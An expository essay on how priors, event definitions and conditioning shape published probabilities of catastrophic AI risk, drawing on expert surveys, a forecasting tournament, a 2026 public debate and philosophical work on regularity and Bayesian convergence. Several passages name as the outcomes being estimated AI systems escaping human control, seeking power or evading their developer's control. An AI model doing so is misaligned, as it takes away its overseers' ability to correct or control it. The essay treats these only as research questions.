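# Priors and Calibration in Probability Estimates of Catastrophic AI Risk

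## What an estimate of catastrophic AI risk says

An estimate of catastrophic AI risk is the probability that a person or group assigns to artificial intelligence causing some very large harm. The harm might come from people who use AI to build weapons or attack infrastructure, or from AI systems that escape human control. Published estimates range from far below one percent to near certainty, and no such catastrophe has happened that could be used to check them. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about AI, and partly because they are estimating the probability of different events, over different periods and under different assumptions. Readers then compare the numbers as if they were all estimates of the same thing.

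### Frequencies and degrees of belief

A probability is commonly read as either a frequency or a degree of belief, also called a credence. An insurer that puts the chance of a house fire at 1 in 400 a year is stating a frequency. It means that about 1 in 400 comparable houses catches fire each year, and it can count them. A credence is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how confident someone is. Someone with a credence of 0.1 in rain tomorrow is as confident of rain as they would be of drawing the only red ball at random from a bag of ten.

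Human extinction by 2100 happens once or not at all. There are no comparable centuries to count, so "a 5% chance" cannot mean that it happens in five of every hundred. It can only express a credence. The frequencies of other events, such as accidents with earlier technologies, may be good evidence for a credence, but they are not frequencies of extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) caution that the probabilities they gathered from 272 experts "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

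Credences are personal, but they have to obey the rules of probability. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. Buying both tickets costs $1.20 and returns exactly one dollar, so they lose 20 cents whether or not it rains.

The rules also fix how a credence should move when evidence arrives. The handiest statement of this, Bayes' rule, uses odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false (20% is odds of 1 to 4):

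posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is someone's credence in a claim before they take the evidence into account, and the posterior is their credence afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose a smoke alarm wakes a couple at night. She thinks the chance of a fire in the house on any one night is 1 in 10,000, which is prior odds of 1 to 9,999. The alarm goes off on 90% of nights with a fire and 0.3% of nights without one, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.003 = 300. Her posterior odds are 300 to 9,999, or a probability of about 3%. He distrusts the old wiring and starts from 1 in 1,000, so his posterior odds are 300 to 999, or a probability of about 23%. They agree on how strong the evidence is, but his estimate is nearly eight times hers because their priors differ. Much of the dispute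 over AI risk may likewise come from different priors.

A forecaster is calibrated when events happen about as often as their stated probabilities imply. For example, about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance happen. Judging calibration therefore requires many forecasts, and the outcome of a single 10% forecast cannot show whether the forecaster is calibrated.

### Stating the event

Before choosing a prior, forecasters have to define the event they are estimating, and the usual terms don't help much. "Existential risk" covers more than extinction. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, follow the philosopher Toby Ord in applying it to threats to humanity's long-term potential, which include futures where people survive in a drastically worse state and can't recover. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining existential catastrophe simply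 as human extinction but rejects the definition, partly because humanity will die out eventually, so extinction is certain unless the definition adds a date or the word "premature". "Global catastrophic risk" is even less precise, and the review *Extinction of the human species* acknowledges that it has no "single crisp definition".

Numerical estimates need a more exact definition than this, and the definitions in use differ. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, described in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), subject specialists and superforecasters (people selected for an excellent record on short-range forecasting questions) were asked about two thresholds. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, sets out the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart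 and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers, used a phrase that covers loss of power as well as death. Joe Carlsmith, who multiplies the probabilities of a chain of premises, asked about AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. Saeri and colleagues asked about 24 kinds of risk on one scale of severity. California put a definition in SB 53, its 2025 statute on the largest AI developers; the text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies.

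| Event | Deadline | Assumption | Source of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | None | Hadshar |
| AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030, 2050 or 2100 | None | Hadshar |
| "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | None in two versions, 100 years in a third | None | Grace and colleagues |
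| Catastrophe from power-seeking AI | 2070 | None | Carlsmith, as reported by Hadshar |
| More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Five years, to late 2030 | Two versions: business as usual, or pragmatic mitigations | Saeri and colleagues |
| More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | None | Not a forecast | AGORA |

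The tournament's lower threshold, a tenth of humanity, is more than 800 million people, some sixteen million times California's 50. It is not clear that any event in recorded history would meet it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that the Black Death and the conquests of Genghis Khan each killed about a fifth of the world's population, but over decades rather than five years. An AI-assisted attack that killed a hundred people could be a catastrophe under Californian law but would fall far below the tournament's threshold.

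The statute also differs in kind from the other definitions because it attaches no probability to anything. It specifies which risks a developer has to assess and report, and only where the model has given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, adds that a fall in share value does not count as loss of property. A company's "catastrophic risk assessment" under this law therefore has little in common with what a forecaster means by "catastrophic risk".

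The events also differ in ways other than size. If AI systems permanently took over every important decision and nobody died, that outcome would fit the wording in the survey of AI researchers but neither of the tournament's definitions. A researcher who thinks this outcome fairly likely will give a high figure in the survey and might have given a low one in the tournament, even with the same beliefs about the future.

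Definitions joined by "or" can also mislead, because "A or B" is at least as probable as the likelier of the two. Someone who hears that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe will probably picture the million deaths, though the experts may have been thinking of the hundred billion dollars. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have concentrated on one kind of harm, for instance because money is easy to quantify. They add that harms at the same level of the scale may not be equally severe, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong nearer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

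### How the figure moves when the belief does not

The effect is easy to see in the tournament because the same panels gave estimates for two severities and three dates. Hadshar reports these medians.

| Panel and event | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, death of over 10% of humanity | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
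| AI experts, death of over 10% of humanity | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

In the bottom two rows, the AI experts' estimates of "risk from AI" range from 0.02% to 12%, a factor of 600. Severity accounts for a factor of four in 2100 and the time horizon accounts for the rest, so none of this range reflects disagreement between the experts and anyone else. The columns show the real disagreement. The experts' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', and because both groups answered an identically worded question, more careful definitions would not remove that gap.

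A single person's estimates also vary with the outcome in question. Hadshar reports that Carlsmith put about 14% on AI systems seeking power by 2070 with very large effects, on the order of a trillion dollars of damage, and 5% on the worst outcome. A newspaper could quote either figure as "Carlsmith's estimate". Hadshar's comparison table lists the 5% in a row headed "extinction", next to Ord's 10% for existential catastrophe by 2120, with a note that definitions and dates differ. People who copy such tables usually leave out the notes.

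Readers can check estimates for consistency, because a narrower event can't be more probable than a wider event that contains it. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers how likely "future AI advances" were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and another group how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The second event is a case of the first, yet its median estimate was 10%, against 5% for the first. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result illustrates how a question's phrasing can shift answers in a direction that the event itself can't justify.

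Assumptions do as much work as dates. An unconditional estimate is a probability for the event, full stop. A conditional estimate is a probability for the event given that something else happens first, and the two are tied together by simple arithmetic. For a catastrophe C and a condition A:

P(C) = P(C given A) × P(A) + P(C given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose two people both think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any work a person can, would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that without it the chance is close to zero. One is 90% sure that AGI will arrive this century, and the other is 20% sure. Their unconditional estimates of catastrophe are about 9% and 2%, and differ only because they disagree about when AGI will arrive.

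Hadshar reports that 78 superforecasters answered follow-up questions after the tournament. Their median estimate for extinction by 2100 had been 0.225%. Supposing that AGI arrives by 2070, it was 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2200. The follow-up also dropped the "fewer than 5,000 people" clause, so its figures are not perfectly comparable with the earlier one. Estimates also depend on which event is supposed. The AI experts gave 6% by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070, but 3% if "transformative AI" does, which the organisers defined by a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Growiec and Prettner use the same term for AI that outperforms people at every economically valuable task, so a figure "given transformative AI" is hard to use without knowing which definition it assumes.

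The condition that causes the most trouble in public argument is how governments and companies respond to AI risk. Saeri and colleagues asked experts to judge each risk under two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no further measures against AI risk. In the other scenario, they adopt pragmatic mitigations. The experts put 18 of the 24 risks at a 10% chance or more of catastrophe within five years under business as usual, and five with mitigations. Both sets of estimates are conditional, and an unconditional forecast also has to include how likely each scenario is. Suppose someone thinks the risk is 20% if nothing more is done and 4% with serious mitigation, and gives serious mitigation a 75% chance. Their unconditional estimate is 0.25 × 20% + 0.75 × 4% = 8%. They could honestly report 20%, 8% or 4%, and a campaigner will tend to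 quote the first figure and a company the last.

An estimate also depends on when it was made. The tournament's forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so their estimates may differ from current ones simply because the evidence has changed.

### The public debate of September 2026

Researchers have long used p(doom) as informal shorthand for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Growiec and Prettner define it more narrowly, as typically the probability of human extinction within this century, and use a separate symbol, p(doom|TAI), for the probability of extinction following the arrival of transformative AI. Most people who quote a p(doom) don't define it this carefully.

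The shorthand reached a very large audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views on X, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed Coxon and put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios also listed older estimates: 10 to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate, that AI causes human extinction; as high as 20% from Elon Musk; and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that things go "really, really badly".

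The figures Axios reports are a poor guide to who is most alarmed, because they describe different outcomes. As reported, only Hubinger's has both an event and a deadline. Hinton's has an event but no deadline. Amodei's is the highest, but its description is the loosest and would fit many bad futures short of extinction, so one person could consistently hold both his 25% and Hubinger's 10%. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, gave no number. He wrote that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without more robust alignment, meaning better ways of making its goals match human ones, he expects them to lose control of it permanently. This strong claim leaves open how likely he thinks the condition is.

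Hubinger's estimate can at least be compared with the tournament's, since both concern extinction. In 2022, the tournament's AI experts gave a median probability of 1.1% for extinction by 2050. Hubinger gives over 10% by about 2036. His probability is higher over a shorter period, so differences in event and time horizon don't explain the gap. Four years of progress in AI might explain some of it, as might the fact that his figure is one person's estimate and the tournament's is a panel's median.

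Axios asked its readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. It added that inside an AI lab, a 10% p(doom) can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. The contrast is partly between frequency and credence, since airlines can calculate a crash rate from past flights and Hubinger has no comparable record to use. That alone doesn't make his number less serious. A passenger who really has a credence of 0.1 that the plane will crash has good reason to get off, whether or not anybody has counted crashes.

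## Which hypotheses need a positive prior probability

Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should move someone from their prior, but not what the prior should be. If they give a hypothesis a prior of zero, no evidence can raise it. They therefore need a positive prior for each hypothesis they want to be able to come to believe, though not every hypothesis needs one. They will also usually predict badly unless they give a positive prior to a hypothesis close to the truth. Some philosophers go further and ask for a positive probability for everything that could possibly happen, but this isn't always possible if probabilities are ordinary real numbers.

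### Why zero is permanent

Take a hypothesis H with a prior of 0, and any evidence E with a probability above 0. "H and E" can't be more probable than H alone, so:

P(H and E) ≤ P(H) = 0

P(H given E) = P(H and E) / P(E) = 0

The same argument applied to "not H" shows that a prior of 1 stays at 1.

Suppose a stranger owns two fair coins and one with heads on both sides. He tosses one of them three times and gets three heads. Tim assumes the stranger picked the coin at random, so his prior odds on the double-headed coin are 1 to 2. Three heads are eight times as probable with that coin as with a fair one, which brings the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Susan is certain the stranger picked a fair coin, so her probability for the double-headed one stays at 0 however many heads he gets.

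If a tail appears, Tim's probability for the double-headed coin also drops to 0 permanently, because that coin can't land tails. This zero comes from the likelihood rather than the prior, and it is justified only if Tim is sure he saw the toss correctly.

The statistician Dennis Lindley coined the name "Cromwell's rule" for the advice to assign probabilities of 0 and 1 only to statements that are logically false or logically true. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Lindley's example was the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. He would give it a probability as small as one in a million, but not zero, because then even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not change his mind.

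### A positive probability for everything possible

The philosophical principle of regularity goes further. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (2025) states it as "Every possible outcome has a positive chance", and many philosophers require the same of credences. The principle is easy to satisfy with finitely many outcomes, but impossible with a continuum of them if probabilities are ordinary real numbers.

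A spinner can stop at any point on a circle. At most two points can have a probability of 1/2 or more, and at most n can have 1/n or more. Any positive probability is at least 1/n for some n, so we could list every point with a positive probability by going through n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. But a circle has more points than even an infinite list can hold, so nearly all of them must have probability 0, even though the spinner has to stop somewhere. The Statlect tutorial *zero probability events* warns readers not to confuse a zero-probability event with one that never happens.

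Statisticians handle this by using densities, which spread probability over ranges rather than assigning it to points. Suppose someone knows nothing about a bent coin and spreads their prior evenly over every possible chance of heads from 0 to 1. Each exact value has probability 0, but the range from 0.6 to 0.8 has probability 20%. Bayes' rule multiplies the density at each value by the probability of the data given that value, then rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. The range from 0.6 to 0.8 rises to 54% after seven heads in ten flips, and to about 97% after 70 heads in 100 flips, even though each exact value in it still has probability 0.

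They do matter to someone who cares about a particular point. On this prior, the hypothesis that the coin is exactly fair has probability 0, and it stays at 0 however evenly the flips fall. Anyone who wants to be able to learn that the coin is fair has to give that hypothesis a positive prior probability. If they give half their prior to exact fairness and spread the other half as before, five heads in ten flips raise the probability of exact fairness from 50% to 73%.

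There is a good argument that no one needs more regularity than this. Pruss (2019), in *Regularity*, points out that a fixed language can probably describe only countably many events, and that a single ordinary probability function can give all of them positive probability. One way is to put weight 1/2 on some point in the first describable event, 1/4 on a point in the second, 1/8 on a point in the third and so on, so that the weights add up to 1. In *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems* (2021), he adds that the cases philosophers argue about most, such as continuous spinners and endless coin tosses, don't come up in scientific practice. He argues that the cases that do come up can be handled with a well-chosen ordinary probability function.

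Other philosophers would rather allow probabilities to be infinitesimal. An infinitesimal is larger than 0 but smaller than 1/n for every positive whole number n, and the hyperreals are a number system that contains infinitesimals. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms both recommended hyperreal credences in 1980, so that a very improbable event could have a different probability from an impossible one. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) suggests how this might work. The chance that a fair coin shows no tails in n tosses is 1/2ⁿ. If n is replaced with the infinite number ω, the chance that the coin never shows tails becomes an infinitesimal.

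Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals don't help even here. Let x be the probability that every toss in an endless series lands heads. The first toss has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, so x is half the probability that all the later tosses land heads. But the later tosses are also an endless series, so the probability that they all land heads should also be x. Then x = x/2, so x must be 0.

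A defender of infinitesimals can deny that the two series have the same probability, since "heads from the second toss on" leaves the first toss open and so covers more cases. *Infinitesimal Probabilities* (Benci, Horsten and Wenmackers 2018) builds a full theory of such probabilities and answers Williamson among others. But these probabilities lose some symmetry. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities* shows that shifting or rotating even a simple set of outcomes can change its regular probability, and concludes that laws of physics that are the same everywhere couldn't determine such chances.

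Alan Hájek describes the dispute as an arms race in which one side adopts a richer number system and the other enlarges the set of outcomes. Defenders of hyperreal probabilities reply that a suitable assignment exists for a set of any size. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek proves that every probability assignment has uncountably many "trouble spots", meaning genuine possibilities to which it gives zero, an infinitesimal, a vague value or no value.

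In *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, Easwaran (2014) argues that the search for better numbers starts from a mistake he calls the "numerical fallacy": assuming that only the number in a probability model can separate the impossible from the merely improbable. An impossible event contains no outcomes, while the spinner's stopping at a given point contains one, so the model distinguishes them even though both get probability 0. He also argues that hyperreals draw finer distinctions than anyone's credences contain. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, offers a counterexample to the ways that Easwaran, Hájek and Bruno de Finetti would use subset relations to help rank events.

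Little of this affects an estimate of AI risk. Whether AI causes an extinction by 2100 is a yes-or-no question, and we can assign a positive probability to each of two possibilities, or to each of two thousand, using ordinary real numbers.

### When the truth is not on the list

Finite lists raise a more practical worry, which is that the true hypothesis may be missing. The statistician Robert Berk worked out in 1966 what happens then. Under suitable conditions, as data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on whichever listed hypothesis is least bad. "Least bad" has an exact meaning here. If p(x) is the true probability of an observation x and h(x) is the probability under the hypothesis, the badness of the hypothesis is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

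D = sum over all x of p(x) × ln( p(x) / h(x) )

This is the average amount, per observation, by which the hypothesis loses to the truth on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and an observer considers only two hypotheses, a 50% chance of heads and a 90% chance, giving each a prior of one half. The true distribution's divergence is 0.082 from the 50% hypothesis and 0.154 from the 90% one, so the evidence should favour the first. After 70 heads in 100 flips, the likelihood ratio in its favour is about 1,260, and the observer is 99.9% sure that the coin is fair. Yet a fair coin would produce 70 or more heads in only about one in 25,000 sets of 100 flips. This is good reason to doubt that the coin is fair, but Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list, and the 90% hypothesis fits the data even worse.

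A small prior on something near the truth would have prevented this. If the observer had given 1% to the hypothesis that the chance of heads is 72%, and split the rest between the other two hypotheses, the same 100 flips would have raised that 1% to nearly 99%. The 72% figure is still wrong, but anyone betting on the next flip would do well with it, so a good approximation to the truth can be enough for prediction.

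It is hard to know what counts as good. Berk's result applies to independent draws from one source, whereas the history of a technology is a single sequence in which each event depends on earlier ones. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) covers this harder case. Another difficulty is that the divergence measures closeness only on the kind of data that people observe. Two hypotheses might predict the behaviour of today's AI systems equally well but disagree completely about much more capable ones. The evidence from today's systems then has a likelihood ratio of 1 between them, so the observer's odds between the two stay the same.

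### Making room for what nobody has thought of

An obvious remedy is to add "none of the above" to the list. The philosopher Abner Shimony called this the catch-all hypothesis. It makes the list complete and gives a positive probability to the possibility that every other hypothesis on it is false. Its prior is hard to choose, but its likelihood is a worse problem. Updating requires the probability of the evidence given that "none of the above" is true, which is an average over all the theories nobody has formulated, weighted by how probable each of them is.

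Investigators of a factory fire might think of two causes, give each a probability of 45%, and leave 10% for anything else. They then find a chemical residue that has a probability of 2% given the first cause and 0.1% given the second. The first cause is now 20 times as probable as the second, however likely the residue is given an unknown cause. But the first cause's own probability does depend on that likelihood. It is 95% if unknown causes never leave such a residue and 8% if they always do, in which case the probability of an unknown cause rises from 10% to 91%.

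Some researchers don't include a catch-all hypothesis for theories they haven't listed. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), which weighs rival theories of consciousness to estimate whether AI systems are conscious, considers reserving some credence for an "Unknown Theory X". The model's developers left it out because they didn't know what prior to give it or what it would predict, and because they expected the broad positions already in the model to cover many of the missing theories. Their reasons are sound, but the resulting probabilities are conditional on the model's list of theories being complete.

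Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn tried to turn the catch-all into a working method, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, set out its main versions. In the "vocal" version, the catch-all has a prior τ and a likelihood x(E), both of which remain symbols without values:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / ( S + τ × x(E) )

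Here S is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the explicit hypotheses. When somebody thinks of a new hypothesis, it receives part of τ as its prior, and the catch-all keeps the rest. In the "silent" version, the agent drops the symbols and reports only probabilities conditional on the current list. The agent then gives a new hypothesis whatever posterior p it chooses and multiplies the probabilities of the old ones by 1 − p. In the factory example, investigators using the silent version would report the ratio of 20 to 1 and say nothing about unknown causes.

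Sterkenburg and de Heide doubt that the symbols mean much, because it is unclear that taking a slice from τ limits anything if τ has no definite value. They also prove that an agent using these versions may never settle on the true hypothesis, even after someone adds it to the list, so the agent lacks a guarantee that ordinary Bayesians have. This can happen when people keep proposing new hypotheses tailored to the data. Suppose someone sees 20 flips of a fair coin and then proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly those results. That hypothesis gives the data a probability of 1, against about one in a million for a fair coin, so even a prior a million times smaller brings it level. The next flip may well refute it, but by then someone can propose another.

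To fix this, they stop new hypotheses from gaining probability from old data. When a hypothesis joins the list, the "forward-looking" agent stipulates that the hypothesis gave past observations the same probability as the agent did at the time. The hypothesis starts with only its share of the catch-all's probability, and gains more only by predicting later observations. Together with a limit on the size of these shares, this restores a version of the guarantee. But the rule is severe. Einstein's theory of gravity won support partly because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades, and under this rule that explanation would not have raised the theory's probability.

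*Unforeseen Evidence* (Piermont 2019) addresses a related problem, in which the evidence concerns possibilities that aren't on the list. A patient who might have disease A, B or C learns from his doctor that C has two variants and that he doesn't have the second. He never assigned a probability to either variant, so he can't simply update. Piermont extends Bayes' rule so that the posterior can cover more possibilities than the prior did, and shows that the logic of updating still restricts what the patient may conclude.

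In theory, we could avoid these problems by starting with every hypothesis already on the list. Ray Solomonoff proposed treating each hypothesis as a computer program that generates predictions. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a hypothesis H the prior 2 to the power −K(H), where K(H) is the length in bits of the shortest program for it. Any "new" hypothesis then had a prior all along, so old evidence can count in its favour. Hypotheses tailored to the evidence also lose their advantage. A program that stores 20 coin flips needs about 20 extra bits, which cuts its prior by a factor of about a million and cancels what it gained by fitting them. However, no computer can calculate K(H) for every hypothesis, let alone run all the programs.

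### The Popperian objection

Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper think the trouble over new hypotheses shows that the whole approach is flawed. Popper held that knowledge grows when people make bold guesses and try to refute them, and that passing a test doesn't make a theory more probable. Vaden Masrani and Ben Chugg, who host the podcast Increments, defended this view in a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira on his show Doom Debates. Shapira put the chance that humanity dies out or collapses within a century above 5%, while Masrani and Chugg refused to give any figure.

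Masrani asked where a Bayesian's hypotheses come from, before anyone assigns them probabilities. Shapira answered with Solomonoff's method, which ideally includes every possible hypothesis from the start, and said that people roughly approximate this. Chugg replied that the difficulty lies in the approximation, because nobody has every hypothesis in their head and each new idea forces people to rearrange all their existing probabilities. Shapira accepted that the ideal is uncomputable, but compared it to a chess program that looks ahead through every possible game. Such a program would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to choose a move, but Shapira argued that thinking of it was still progress towards a computer that plays well. Masrani said that he had no idea how people come up with conjectures either.

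Chugg is right that the ideal doesn't tell a person with a finite brain what to do with a new idea, and work on open-minded Bayesianism addresses that problem. This is an objection to treating Bayes' rule as a complete account of how people reason, but it gives no reason to distrust the rule for comparing hypotheses people already have.

The two sides also treat failed theories differently. Masrani said he drops a hypothesis completely once the evidence against it is strong enough, but would revive it if a new reason appeared. A Bayesian has to keep a small positive probability on the hypothesis to be able to revive it, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of 0. Masrani doesn't have to do this because he doesn't claim to update by Bayes' rule.

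Masrani's boldest argument was that scientists should prefer improbable theories. Popper measured the content of a statement by what follows from it, and a statement with more content is less probable, or at best equally probable. For example, "it is Monday and it is raining" can't be more probable than "it is Monday". Masrani said that if scientists wanted high probabilities, they could fill their textbooks with tautologies. This is true, but scientists can use Bayes' rule without seeking out probable statements. As long as a bold theory's prior is above 0, it can start out tiny and the theory can still become much more probable when a risky prediction comes true.

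Shapira tried to narrow the disagreement with an example. A drunk guest at a party flips an ordinary-looking quarter ten times, gets an unremarkable mixture of heads and tails, and announces that this coin always produces exactly that sequence. Masrani wanted to flip it again, but Shapira ruled that out. Masrani and Chugg then called the claim implausible because they knew of no way for a coin to behave like that. Asked for his own prior, Shapira said 97% for a fair coin and 3% for some kind of trick. His numbers are consistent. If he spreads the 3% evenly over the 1,024 sequences that a trick coin might produce, this sequence gets a prior of about 1 in 34,000. Ten matching flips multiply its odds against the fair coin by 1,024, which raises its probability to 3%. Chugg remarked that he and Masrani were giving the same reasons as Shapira, but without adding a number.

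Masrani was happy to rate the strength of a belief on a ten-point scale, but he objected to calling the rating a probability because people then compare it with figures of a different kind. He gave the example of Toby Ord's book. *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten and ranks it against volcanic eruptions, whose rate geologists can estimate from the record. Shapira pointed out that Masrani and Chugg would both gladly stake $10 against $1,000 on either candidate in the coming presidential election, and so were already comparing probabilities. Chugg agreed that he would take the bet, but denied that this made his degree of belief the same kind of quantity as a statistician's probability. The warning about mixing the two kinds of figure is fair, but it concerns how people present and compare credences. Someone could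 heed it and still update by Bayes' rule.

### Are Bayesians certain of their own success?

Bayesians often answer worries about the prior by saying that enough evidence will swamp it. Leonard Savage gave the classic version of this argument in 1954. *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, by Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, explains his result. If several investigators share a finite list of hypotheses, none of them gives any hypothesis a prior probability of 0 or 1, and they all see the same growing random sample, then with probability approaching 1 their credences will all concentrate on the one true hypothesis.

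A theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1953 covers many more cases. It requires countable additivity, which means that when no two events in an infinite list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens is the sum of their separate probabilities. *Deceptive Credences* (Gong, Kadane and colleagues, 2021) states the result for any hypothesis about an infinite sequence of observations: with probability 1, the agent's posterior for the hypothesis goes to 1 if it is true and to 0 if it is false.

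The probability in that last sentence is the agent's own. The theorem allows for sequences on which the agent never learns the truth, but the agent gives them a total probability of 0. Gordon Belot argued in 2013 that this is a flaw, because the sequences on which learning fails may be "typical" in a topological sense. A set of sequences is negligible in this sense if every finite run of data can continue in some way that leaves the set for good, or if the set is the union of an endless list of such sets. A set is typical if everything outside it is negligible. A Bayesian may therefore be certain that what typically happens will not happen, and no evidence will change that. Belot concluded that the convergence theorems "constitute a real liability for Bayesianism by forbidding a reasonable epistemological modesty". His *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) makes a similar objection about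 forecasting, where a theorem of Philip Dawid's implies that Bayesians are certain they will be calibrated.

Cisewski and colleagues reply that meeting Belot's standard of modesty requires an immodest prior. With probability 1, a fair coin flipped endlessly produces a sequence in which the share of heads settles at one half. Yet the set of all such sequences is negligible by Belot's topological standard. In a typical sequence, the share of heads swings forever between values close to 0 and values close to 1. Someone who gave probability 0 to every negligible set would have to be certain, before flipping a coin, that the share of heads would swing this way, and no number of flips with a steady share near one half would change their mind. The reply shows that "typical" in this sense is a poor guide to what anyone should expect. But it doesn't make Doob's theorem evidence that Bayesians succeed,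 since the theorem still measures their success by their own prior.

Adam Elga answered Belot differently in 2016. He noted that Savage and de Finetti did not require countable additivity, only that probabilities add up for finite lists of events. This weaker rule allows a lottery over all the whole numbers in which each number has probability 0 and some number is sure to win. Elga described a credence function that follows the weaker rule and whose owner is certain that their posterior for a particular hypothesis will fail to converge on the truth, so a coherent Bayesian doesn't have to expect convergence. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart later found credences that give a positive probability to every failure set that is typical in Belot's sense.

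Gong and colleagues, again including Seidenfeld, doubt that such credences deserve the name "modest". With some of them, when learning fails, the posterior approaches 1 for a false hypothesis, and the agent cannot tell this apart from approaching 1 for a true one. The agent admits in advance that this may happen, but then becomes just as certain as anyone else. *Almost-Uniform Bayesian Convergence to the Truth Is Not Characterized by Countable Additivity* (2026) continues the work on the connection between additivity and convergence.

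None of these theorems helps much in estimating the risk from AI, because they describe what happens as the number of observations grows without limit. Forecasters will have to act while their priors still affect their estimates.

### What the rule implies for AI risk

Under Cromwell's rule, forecasters should not start with a prior of 0. A catastrophe could happen in many ways, and a prior of 0 for it requires a prior of 0 for every one of them, including those nobody has described, which seems hard to justify. But the rule doesn't determine which positive number forecasters should choose. Suppose researchers make three successive discoveries, each 100 times more probable if AI is going to cause a catastrophe than if it isn't, and all independent of one another under either hypothesis.

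| Prior | After one discovery | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in a trillion | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 99% | 99.99% |

Only the first row breaks the rule. Someone who starts at one in a trillion complies with it, but would need six such discoveries to reach even odds. Coherence also permits the opposite extreme. Cisewski and colleagues mention a person who wakes every morning thinking that the world will very probably end that afternoon, and who violates no law of probability. So people who say they can't rule out an AI catastrophe are saying only that their probability isn't 0. That alone is not a reason to think the probability is large or to act on it. Estimating its size requires other evidence and arguments, such as the record of comparable cases.

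Masrani came close to illustrating this in the debate. He put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and the Mayan apocalypse, and when Shapira asked about human extinction from any cause, he wouldn't say whether the chance was above one in a million. But he also said that he might have missed some of the argument for AI doom and was open to changing his mind. A Bayesian with a prior of 0 couldn't honestly say that, though what he said is compatible with every other row of the table.

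## Choosing the size of the prior and updating it

Forecasters have set priors for AI catastrophe by using formulas for events that have never happened, borrowing rates from cases that seem similar, and counting the possible outcomes. These methods can give priors from far below 1% to over 90%, and much of that spread comes from choices that have little to do with AI.

### The rule of succession

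In the eighteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, applies to any repeated trial that either succeeds or fails. After n trials with s successes, the probability that the next one succeeds is:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

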